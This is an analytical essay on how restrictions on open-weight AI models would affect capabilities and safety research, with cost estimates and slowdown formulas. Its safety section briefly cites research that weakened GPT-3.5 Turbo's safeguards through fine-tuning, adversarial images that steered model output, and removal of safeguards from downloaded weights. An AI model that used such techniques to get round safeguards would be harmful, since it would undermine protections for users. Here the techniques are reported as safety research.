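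Few of the strongest labs depend on this choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their own agents. DeepSeek and Moonshot can also use their own models, and would keep them even if they could no longer publish the weights. Most universities and startups can buy a closed agent, though not as much use of it as OpenAI's researchers get. A restriction on open weights would mainly hurt researchers who can't afford enough closed-model use, whose code has to stay on their own machines, or whose country the provider doesn't serve. They could keep today's open agents, but these would soon fall behind. OpenAI's agents completed twice as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October as in March.

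## Research that does need open weights

Researchers who want to change a model or study its internals usually need open weights, because a closed model's API returns text and little else. Their work is the best evidence against the claim that open weights matter little. Researchers who only want a model to write code or answer questions can switch to a closed one.

### Why an interface isn't enough

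Fine-tuning software compares a model's output with an example answer, then works back through every layer to calculate how each weight should change, which requires access to the weights. A closed developer can run this calculation for a customer, as OpenAI does, but the customer can choose only from the methods on offer. *DAPO* changed how far one step of reinforcement learning could raise a token's probability and which problems the training skipped. A service with only a few settings would not have allowed those changes.

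Other kinds of research give outsiders even less to work with.

| Work | What researchers do | Why a closed model's answers aren't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Average the weights of several models | They need the numbers to average them |
| Compression | Store the weights less precisely, or remove some | They have to alter the weights and measure the damage |
| Faster inference | For example, have a small model draft several tokens for a large one to check at once | They need the large model's probabilities and control over how it runs |
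| Study of internals | Record or change the signals between layers | The signals never leave the developer's machines |

Compression is a practical example of this work. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at four bits, so it fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory instead of two. Rounding the weights introduces errors, so researchers try different ways of rounding and test the model after each one.

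Closed labs could give outsiders much more access than they do now. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for customers, has announced a service for training Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Customers can run the model, calculate changes to all its weights, apply them and save the result, while Fireworks handles the hardware. Nothing technical stops OpenAI from selling the same access to its own models. Miller and colleagues think closed developers limit access because more of it could expose valuable secrets. Outsiders therefore depend on open weights for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning partly because of business decisions that could change. They would still need a copy of the weights to run a model on their own machines or merge it with someone else's.

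### How CSET found 258 papers

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose eight open model families, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama 3 in April 2024. A family generally needed a model among the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face and at least four entries on the site's performance leaderboard. The team relaxed these rules for two Qwen families so the sample would be less American.

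For each model family, they searched the titles and abstracts in a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers with at least two citations. They dropped papers that only mentioned or prompted a model. For the rest, they recorded a use only if they could quote a passage that showed it. This left 258 of 557 papers, or 242 of 516 after removing duplicates.

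The same kind of review of the most cited papers on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3 found 129 that used the models, all by prompting. A separate search found the eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model.

The two samples can't show how often research needs weights, because the team deliberately excluded prompting from the open sample. The closed sample is more informative because its selection didn't exclude papers that did more than prompt GPT-4 or Claude, yet none turned up. Prompting still has many research uses, including testing models, labelling data and generating training examples. In one project, researchers had GPT-4 produce over a million ratings and comments on other models' answers for use in training.

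Many of the papers that needed weights are clearly capabilities research. Of the 174 that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data, but others developed new methods. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without changing most of its parameters, in a paper that now has over 4,000 citations. A team from the University of Virginia and Princeton found a simpler way to train models on people's preferences, and said that one of the resulting models was the strongest 8-billion-parameter model. Nvidia's researchers cut a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model down to 8 billion, and it beat all similarly sized models on common tests. Meta's own researchers extended the length of text that Llama 2 could handle.

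The count may be slightly too high. One of the team's examples of modifying GPT-2 matches FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. But *FlashAttention* (2022) describes training GPT-2 on a public dataset, which required the model's architecture but not its finished weights. The count is also partly out of date. Miller and colleagues counted a popular form of preference training as requiring weights because OpenAI's service didn't offer it when the research was done, but OpenAI has since added it.

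The larger problem is that the sample misses nearly all the work done inside frontier labs. Their staff publish little of what they do with their own models, and a paper about an internal model wouldn't name Llama or Mistral in its abstract. The sample therefore shows that outsiders need access to some model's weights for many kinds of work, but it provides very little evidence about whether the people building the strongest models need anyone else's weights.

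### What people built on Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, whose developers released its weights in August 2022, is the image model people usually cite as a case of open weights speeding up progress. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, one of the best-known tools built on it, which was developed at Stanford. With ControlNet, a user can supply a sketch, an outline or a stick figure along with the written prompt to specify details that are hard to describe in words, such as the exact angle of each of a dancer's arms.

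ControlNet freezes the original model and makes a trainable copy of part of it, 12 encoding blocks and one middle block. The copy receives the sketch and passes signals back to the frozen model through connecting layers whose weights all start at zero, so at first the copy adds nothing and the model draws as it did before. Training can still change these weights, because if a layer's output is w × x, increasing w from zero changes the output in proportion to x. The copy's influence then grows gradually, without damaging what the model already knows. Zhang and his co-authors found that this worked with fewer than 50,000 training images as well as with more than a million.

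Nobody could have built ControlNet through an API, because it copies the image model's layers and feeds signals into the middle of the model. Research can also combine open and closed models. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) uses GPT-4 to write sketches as code and extends ControlNet to follow them. The researchers only had to prompt GPT-4 but had to retrain the image model.

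Microsoft's researchers published LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a method that takes less compute than full fine-tuning, in June 2021, more than a year before Stable Diffusion came out. They developed it for language models, although some people credit it to Stable Diffusion, whose users helped to make it popular. LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original matrix of weights, which stays fixed. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of width eight have 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The researchers tested the method on GPT-3 as well as on open models, since Microsoft had access to GPT-3's weights.

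Even without LoRA, the image case shows that a good open model can attract inventive work that its developers hadn't planned. It is less clear that open language models would attract similar work. Users of an image model wanted control that they couldn't put into words, so they had to change the model. People can get much of what they want from a language model by asking for it or by building software around an API. ControlNet also made an existing model easier to direct, which is different from finding a way to train a much stronger one.

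### Which models teach best

Training on a stronger model's answers can improve a student model a great deal, but in tests by several groups, the strongest closed model was not the best teacher.

For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. To compare teacher models, they had each one answer the same kinds of questions, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on 31,600 answers, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests. The student averaged 44.2% when the maths teacher was QwQ-32B, a fairly small Qwen model, and 41.6% when it was DeepSeek-R1, although R1 beats QwQ by 8 points on the GPQA science questions and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance problems. Both teachers have open weights. The team used closed models only for a smaller job, in which OpenAI's cheaper models helped pick out the hard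 questions.

The same pattern appears in work on agents. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model with the best benchmark scores isn't necessarily the best teacher, and used the open-weight GLM-4.7 as its default teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison, keeping only tasks that all four of its teachers had solved and training student models on 8,100 solutions from each. The scores below are from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

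| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude did best on the tasks, but the student models trained on its solutions did worst. Yang and colleagues think this is because Claude took shortcuts. DeepSeek's model looked at a relevant file or folder before 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude, so its students could see how to find out what a task required. Excluding these checks from the DeepSeek training data lowered the larger student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while excluding the same number of steps at random lowered it only to 19.1%. DeepSeek's solutions were also longer, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because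 students trained on its longest successful solutions did worse than those trained on its shortest ones.

The experiment favours weaker teachers in one respect, because it used only tasks that every teacher could solve. This left out the tasks that only Claude could solve, which are the ones a lab would most want a stronger teacher for. The students were also small, and a stronger student might follow Claude's brief solutions without trouble.

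Lambert says that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". He suggests that open models may also be easier to distill from because researchers can modify them. Later projects have used open teachers successfully. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares two possible teachers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for a dataset that improved three Qwen3.5 models by 13 to 15 percentage points.

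These results make open models more important to capabilities research than their benchmark rankings suggest. But a student model trained on a teacher's text doesn't need the teacher's weights. If Zhipu AI stopped releasing GLM's weights but kept selling access, researchers could collect much the same answers, as long as the company still showed the model's reasoning and allowed people to train on it.

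Permission seems to have mattered for Inkling, a model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The company says it pretrained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the fine-tuning in the final training phase. According to the company, though, it was only the start of post-training and used a small fraction of the compute, most of which went into reinforcement learning with over 30 million attempts. The Kimi data gave the model a starting point for that reinforcement learning.

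*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, emphasizes that an American lab could legally learn from a Chinese open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the same use of their models. It considers the amount of Kimi data irrelevant. Sequoia wants American labs to sell training rights to approved companies. Companies like Thinking Machines would then have less need for open models as teachers.

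### Building on someone else's base model

A base model is harder to replace than a teacher, because researchers need a model's weights to continue training it. According to *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), researchers prefer to start from a model that has had no post-training because they can see the effects of their own data more clearly, and the data doesn't clash with a style the model has already learned. The study used five such models from the Qwen and Llama families.

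By a rough calculation, Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments on open weights for about a seventy-fifth of what pretraining the base model would have cost. Each comparison they made with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 160 hours of chip time, or $320 at an assumed $2 an hour. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model of that size. At 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, one chip would need 1.2 million hours, at a cost of $2.4 million. Universities could share the expense of training a base model, since one can serve many projects, but few could pay for it alone.

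Companies also build on open base models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several American developers have done so. The best-documented case is Cursor's coding model, Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large, mostly code dataset, then updated all the weights with reinforcement learning. To make the model faster, Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead and trained them to match the main model's exact probabilities. No closed developer gives outsiders all the access these steps require.

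The resulting model scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a score Cursor calls comparable to those of the best systems. Its successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same Kimi checkpoint and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. These models show that a company can get close to the frontier in a commercially important field without pretraining its own model. Because they are specialised, they don't refute the narrower claim that open weights rarely help anyone build a *generally* stronger model than the best closed ones.

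eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users noticed references to Kimi. A Cursor vice president put the base model's share of the total compute at about a quarter. If Moonshot's run took one unit of compute, then, Cursor spent three, and doing everything itself would have cost a third more. But this leaves out Moonshot's experiments. If the final run took a fifth of Moonshot's research compute, the total would be five units, more than Cursor's own contribution. Cursor could have avoided some of those experiments by reading papers, though it would still have needed people who knew how to pretrain a model with a trillion parameters.

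Cursor also published findings that other labs can use. In tests on a smaller Qwen model, it found that the better a model predicted code after continued pretraining, the more it gained from reinforcement learning. It also found that reinforcement learning improved Composer's results both on average and when the model got many tries at a problem. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Researchers at a closed lab may already have known both findings, but Cursor made them available to outsiders.

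### What weights reveal that a paper doesn't

Anyone who downloads a model gets a list of its matrices and their sizes, a configuration file and usually the code to run it. They can work out the whole architecture from these, including details that the developer never mentioned. In Inkling's released configuration, for example, Raschka found a step that normalises the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Thinking Machines' announcement leaves this step out, although it describes the attention layers and says that the model's division into specialised parts, called experts, largely follows DeepSeek-V3.

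With the weights, researchers can also record which experts handle which kinds of text, or switch off a layer and see what the model can no longer do. This could suggest ideas for a better design. But a lab would still have to train models with and without the extra normalisation step to find out whether it helped.

The weights reveal much less about how a developer trained the model. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's V4 paper has more than 50 pages on architecture and training but only two paragraphs on the data. Anyone can download V4, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows what was in its training data. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found almost nothing of interest in Inkling's training data documentation. A release therefore helps rivals fill gaps in their knowledge of the architecture, which is often the best-documented part already, but leaves the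 data secret. Developers could reveal the same architectural details by publishing the configuration and code without the weights, but they would have less reason to.

### Whether safety research would lose more

The CSET study doesn't show whether safety research depends on open weights more than capabilities research does, because Miller and colleagues sorted papers by what researchers did to a model, not why. The most common uses were fine-tuning, compression and examination. Fine-tuning and compression mostly make models more capable or efficient. Examination, the most important use for safety, appeared in 27% of the papers. Even if all of those were about safety, most of the weight-dependent papers would probably still be about performance, so capabilities research might lose more projects without open weights.

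The more important question is how much of each field's progress would stop without open weights. The strongest capabilities research takes place in labs that have their own weights. Those labs also do safety research, but only outsiders can provide an independent check. A capabilities researcher who lost access to open models could join a lab and carry on, but someone who joined a lab to audit its models would no longer be independent.

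Some safety research needs weights. Researchers in Singapore identified several layers critical to safety in Llama 2 and Mistral, then edited them so that the models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Another team used models' internals to design images that controlled the output more than 80% of the time. Work like this can uncover problems that testers wouldn't find just by asking the models questions.

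However, outsiders can do a lot through an API. Researchers have prompted closed models to test them for bias, false statements and vulnerability to jailbreaks. One team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with a handful of examples, and found that fine-tuning on 50,000 harmless examples could weaken them too. Another team prompted models to state their confidence in their answers, which worked about as well as methods that use a model's internals, though the team said access to the model's probabilities would have helped.

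Safety researchers could also keep using the models that are already public. A method for tracing how a model reaches an answer may work as well on Llama 3 as on a newer model. But the most worrying behaviour may appear only in stronger models, in which case old weights would be much less useful. Capabilities researchers face a similar problem when their base models age, but they can often show that a training method works by comparing two weak models. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a particular strong model is deceiving people has to study that model or one much like it.

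A restriction would also remove some of the demand for this research. If developers stop releasing new open-weight models, it becomes much less urgent to know how easily users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded one. A government could also require labs to give approved safety researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get, which would make up for part of the loss of open weights.

Without open weights, independent research on the internals of new models would probably lose a larger share of its work than capabilities research as a whole. The same can't be said of safety research in general, because so much of it involves testing what models do. Nobody has sorted weight-dependent papers by purpose and checked which ones influenced later models or safeguards, so the size of the difference is unknown.

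## Estimating how much a restriction on open weights would slow research

How much a restriction on open weights would slow research depends first on what governments restrict. A government could ban developers from publishing new models above some threshold, ban its own companies and universities from using foreign weights, or make developers wait before publishing. It could act alone or agree on common rules with other countries.

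### Bans, limits on use, and delays

Training compute is the simplest measure for setting a ban's threshold, but it can block the wrong models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, while Moonshot used only 3 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2, released a year later. A limit of 10²⁵ calculations would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B but allowed Kimi K2, which scores about seven points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. A limit based on test results would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test each model before its release.

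A restriction on only the strongest open models would not affect most academic work, because the open models used in language-processing papers are mostly small. It would have more effect on teams like Cursor's, which built on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

How much a restriction on open weights would slow research depends on which country imposes it and whether it limits use or release. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 come from China, with rare exceptions such as Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron. If the United States barred its researchers from using Chinese weights, they would lose most of the best open models, while researchers elsewhere would keep them. If it only barred American developers from publishing weights, researchers everywhere could keep using Chinese models. The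 whole field would lose a lot only if China stopped releasing models, whether or not the United States did too.

A compulsory delay would also affect Chinese releases more than American ones. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish the weights 10 to 14 days after a model comes out, while American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish them at all. A three-month wait would therefore hold back Chinese releases by about 11 weeks but change little for many American ones.

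None of these rules would remove the copies that people have already downloaded. But a ban could reach hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, as Tech Policy Press points out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls would work better for large models than for small ones, since an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each and fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few university groups own that much hardware, so most would need a cloud company to run the model.

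### What governments have proposed

In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was considering sanctions and Entity List designations (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Entity List restricts what American companies may export to the firms on it, so listing Moonshot would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models. RedMonk reports that the White House also floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

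By June, a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October, it had still not listed any of them over distillation or imposed a general ban on Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, instead describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

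Congress is considering broader powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before any release. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

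These bills target dangerous models in general rather than open weights. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting a ban on open weights but supports compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Such tests could still stop more open releases than closed ones, because a closed developer can use safeguards it controls to pass, whereas users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

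China has gone further in practice. In October, its Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including technology for large models and agents, to its list of controlled exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies must already register before they transfer ownership of such technology abroad or license it for use there. The proposed controls don't apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. They also exclude access through APIs, and the ministry promised simplified licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

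Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to a state-linked social media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The rules have therefore not stopped Chinese open releases so far, but they would give Beijing a way to stop them. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

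### A rough formula

Nobody has measured how much a restriction would slow research, but a simple formula shows what the answer depends on:

slowdown = Σ (share of progress) × (loss without open weights) × (1 − substitution)

The sum runs over the kinds of work that produce progress. The share is the part of a group's progress that comes from one kind of work. The loss is the part of that progress that the group would lose without open weights if it changed nothing else. Substitution is the fraction of the loss that the group would recover by other means, such as paying for a closed model or training its own.

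The estimate below is for a strict ban in all the important countries, after today's open models have become too old to be useful. Every number in the table is an unmeasured assumption, meant to fit what is known about each kind of work.

| Assumption | Share of progress | Loss, frontier lab | Loss, follower lab | Loss, university group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and architecture | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
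| Data | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Post-training | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Substitution, all three kinds | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A frontier lab would lose little, because it can do nearly everything with its own models, though even Meta reportedly used other companies' open models while training Muse Spark. A follower lab also has its own base model, but it would lose the use of open models as teachers and the chance to inspect its rivals' designs. A university group can rarely afford a base model good enough for research on post-training, so its assumed loss there is close to total. The papers CSET reviewed confirm that many outside researchers need weights, but they don't establish whether the right figure is 0.9 or 0.6.

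For the follower lab, the calculation is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.115

so its research slows by 11.5%. It then works at 88.5% of its old pace, and twelve months of work takes 12 / 0.885, or about 13.6 months. The same steps give a slowdown of 2.5% for the frontier lab, which needs 12.3 months, and 53% for the university group, which needs 25.4. More than half of the university group's slowdown comes from post-training.

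Substitution is probably the hardest of these inputs to guess, so the next table varies it and keeps the other assumptions the same. The figures in brackets are the number of months needed to do twelve months of work.

| Assumed substitution | Frontier lab | Follower lab | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% (12.6) | 23% (15.6) | 66% (35.3) |
| 0.2 | 4% (12.5) | 18% (14.7) | 53% (25.4) |
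| 0.5 | 2.5% (12.3) | 11.5% (13.6) | 33% (17.9) |
| 0.8 | 1% (12.1) | 5% (12.6) | 13% (13.8) |

Substitution makes little difference for a frontier lab because the lab would have little to replace. Even if its assumed losses were tripled to 0.15 each, it would slow by only 7.5% at a substitution of 0.5, and a year's research would take about 13 months.

For a university group, the extra time ranges from less than two months to almost two years, depending largely on what governments and companies do alongside the ban. Closed developers could let customers train all of a model's weights, as Fireworks AI does for Kimi K2.5. A public laboratory could pretrain a base model and let approved universities work on it. Either would raise substitution considerably. If closed developers instead kept their current limits on fine-tuning, a substitution estimate of 0.2 might be too high for research on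 new training methods.

A narrower restriction would also make it easier for researchers to substitute other open models. If the United States alone stopped its developers from publishing weights, American researchers could switch to Chinese models and lose very little. If China did the same, they would have to rely on models released by developers in other countries.

### When one missing input stops the work

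The formula adds up the kinds of work as though each could continue without the others, which often isn't true. Suppose the university group can't get any usable base model, so its loss in post-training is 1 and it can substitute nothing. With its other inputs unchanged, the formula gives a slowdown of 64%, and twelve months of work would take 33 months. But a group that studies reinforcement learning for language models would never finish, because its ideas and data are useless without a model to train.

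A different formula handles this better. If the shares are shares of working time, and the group has to finish every kind of work before the project is done, then the time needed grows by a factor of

Σ share / (1 − loss × (1 − substitution))

For the follower lab, this is 0.3/0.9 + 0.3/0.85 + 0.4/0.9, or 1.13, which again gives 13.6 months. For the university group with the original assumptions, it is 0.3/0.68 + 0.3/0.52 + 0.4/0.28, or 2.45, which gives 29 months instead of 25. The last term grows without limit as the group's remaining ability to do post-training approaches zero.

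Adding is therefore accurate enough when the losses are small, as they are for the labs, but it can badly understate the harm to a group that loses something essential. However, researchers can change topics. A group that can no longer study post-training might work on architectures or optimisers, which it can test on small models. The first formula may be closer to the truth for a whole university department, while the second is more realistic for a single project.

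### How the loss would grow

Both formulas apply only once today's weights are no longer useful, but researchers would still have copies of those weights when a ban began. Suppose the university group's slowdown grew steadily from nothing to the full 53% over two years. Its first twelve months of work would then take about 14 months rather than 25. Early evidence that a ban had done little harm would therefore not be a guide to its later effects.

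Under a delay, the loss would stop growing. Under the same assumption, researchers who always had to use models six months older than they otherwise would use would suffer a quarter of the full loss. The university group would slow by about 13% and stay at that pace.

These estimates assume that developers would otherwise keep publishing their best models, and they may not. Moonshot put Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2, and Meta hadn't released the weights of Muse Spark when RedMonk was writing. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. If developers close their models for commercial reasons, a ban would take less away from researchers, because they would lose those weights anyway.

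### Indirect effects

A ban would also change how companies and investors behave. Frontier labs, for instance, would have less outside research to use, so slower research elsewhere could hurt them more than their own lack of open weights.

If a frontier lab got 10% of its progress from university research and 20% from methods that follower labs publish, slowdowns of 53% at universities and 11.5% at follower labs would cut its progress by 5.3% and 2.3%, or 7.6% in total. If its own staff made up for half of this, the loss would be 3.8%, still more than the 2.5% it would lose directly from its own use of open weights. Together, the two effects would make twelve months of work take 12.8 months. Nobody knows the true shares, and 10% may be too high for universities, since much of their research never reaches a leading model. Still, this indirect effect is a stronger argument that open weights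 matter to the frontier than the frontier labs' own use of them.

The loss would be much larger if technical reports disappeared along with the releases. In the same example, the frontier lab would lose the whole 20% it gets from follower labs, or 10% after making up for half of it. Some developers would probably keep publishing, because papers help them recruit researchers and build a reputation. But labs also seem to become more open when others do. Several Chinese labs began releasing weights after DeepSeek published R1, and Epoch AI notes that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. A ban might similarly lead labs to publish less as others become more closed.

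A restriction on open weights could reduce price competition, which might either slow research or speed it up. RedMonk puts the cost of Kimi K3 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and a third that of Claude Fable 5. Any company with enough chips can run an open model and, if the licence allows, sell access to it, which pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. Without that pressure, universities and startups might pay more to use models and run fewer experiments. But the frontier labs would earn more and could spend the money on compute. Moonshot could still sell cheap access to K3 as a closed model, which China's proposed controls would allow.

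The effect on investment is just as uncertain. Brookings argues that banning Chinese open models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares this to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices. The comparison fits a ban on foreign models better than a general limit on publishing weights, under which Chinese and American companies would still compete through their APIs.

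Investors might put more money into model development if developers couldn't give their models away. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." But some companies publish models to sell something else. Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, and it would have less reason to train them if it had to keep them private. Losing technical reports and having less outside research to draw on would clearly slow capabilities work, while changes in prices and investment could slow it or speed it up.

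### Why a short capability lag proves little

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the capability index. In October 2025 the average was about three months, or 7 points. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind. Uren cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that put the lag at four to seven months, depending on the measure.

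The lag measures how soon an open model reaches a level that a closed one has already reached. Even a lag this short doesn't show that open models are advancing the frontier, because a developer can stay close behind by learning from the leaders and buying more chips, without helping them.

Open models could influence frontier research even if they lag far behind closed ones, because a frontier lab can adopt a good method from a developer whose models are a year behind. DeepSeek, for example, invented MLA and GRPO with less compute than the leading labs had. To find out whether open releases speed up frontier research, we would need to know which methods the leading labs took from them and how much each one helped, which the labs don't publish.

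The lag would be an even worse measure of a ban's effects. If every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the lag would grow by a month every month, even if DeepSeek and Moonshot kept improving their now private models and the frontier didn't slow at all. A slowdown at the frontier, by contrast, would be almost undetectable. A lag of 8 points and four months implies that the best models gain about 24 points a year. A 2.5% slowdown would reduce that gain by 0.6 points, less than a tenth of the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

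The lag between open and closed models is more useful for judging what outside researchers would lose. When open models are only a few months behind, researchers can use them for nearly everything they would otherwise do with a closed model, so losing access would hurt their work more than if open models were years behind.

### Restrictions on other inputs

Governments and companies can also restrict closed models, publication, staff movement and compute. The table compares who would lose what.

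| Restriction | Frontier lab | Follower lab | University group | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New open weights | Very little | Open teachers and rivals' designs | Most research on post-training | Older weights, closed models |
| Access to closed models | Almost nothing | Cheap training data, the best coding agents | Coding agents, graders, training data | Resellers, open models, human experts |
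| Publication | Outside ideas | Most of the leaders' disclosed methods | Outside ideas and its own audience | Conversation, job moves, its own tests |
| Staff movement | Recruits from rivals | Recruits who have done large training runs | Fairly little | Conversation, publication |
| Compute | Experiments and large training runs | The same, from a smaller base | Larger experiments | More efficient methods, rented or smuggled chips |

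Losing closed models might slow a follower lab more than losing open ones. Distillation may save such a lab several times the compute of its final training runs, and the strongest agents are closed. If the losses are 0.1 for ideas, 0.6 for data and 0.3 for post-training, with the same substitution of 0.5 as before, the slowdown is 16.5%, compared with 11.5% for open weights. A frontier lab would slow very little, since it has its own models.

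Ending publication would slow frontier labs more than restricting open weights would. If a frontier lab gets 30% of its progress from outside work, as in the example above, and could replace half of that, its progress would slow by 15%. No government has proposed ending publication, but companies are moving some way towards it by holding back papers.

The effect of limits on staff movement is harder to estimate. Such limits would do most to protect tacit knowledge and would make it harder for experienced researchers to start new labs, but simple ideas would still get out.

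Compute is the most important input, as Mertens and colleagues found for the best models. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, with staff unchanged, halving a lab's compute slows its progress by 29%, so 12 months of work takes 17. On the same assumption, the frontier lab's 2.5% slowdown is equivalent to losing 5% of its compute, and the follower lab's 11.5% slowdown is equivalent to losing 22%. A leading lab that triples its compute budget in a year, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026, would make up for the loss of open weights within weeks.

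A recent US rule may provide a real test. On 16 November 2026 it tightened controls on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Foreign data centres that serve companies in China must now identify the end users. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to 12 or more. These forecasts were made within two weeks of the rule. If they come true, the effect on Moonshot would be far larger than the 11.5% estimated for losing open weights, though a lab that releases half as often doesn't necessarily do half as much research.

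Just Security argues that export controls on chips can buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and the communities that adapt them spread innovation around the world. Open weights let people with few chips use and adapt a strong model, but those people still lack the compute to train a stronger one. The argument is therefore more convincing about the spread of AI than about the frontier.

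Restrictions can also compound, because researchers who lose one input usually fall back on another. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are cutting off Chinese developers' access to their models while the U.S. government limits their access to chips. Open models from other developers are one of the few replacements such a lab has left. If a ban removed those too, the lab's substitution might fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the slowdown from losing open weights would rise from 11.5% to 18%.
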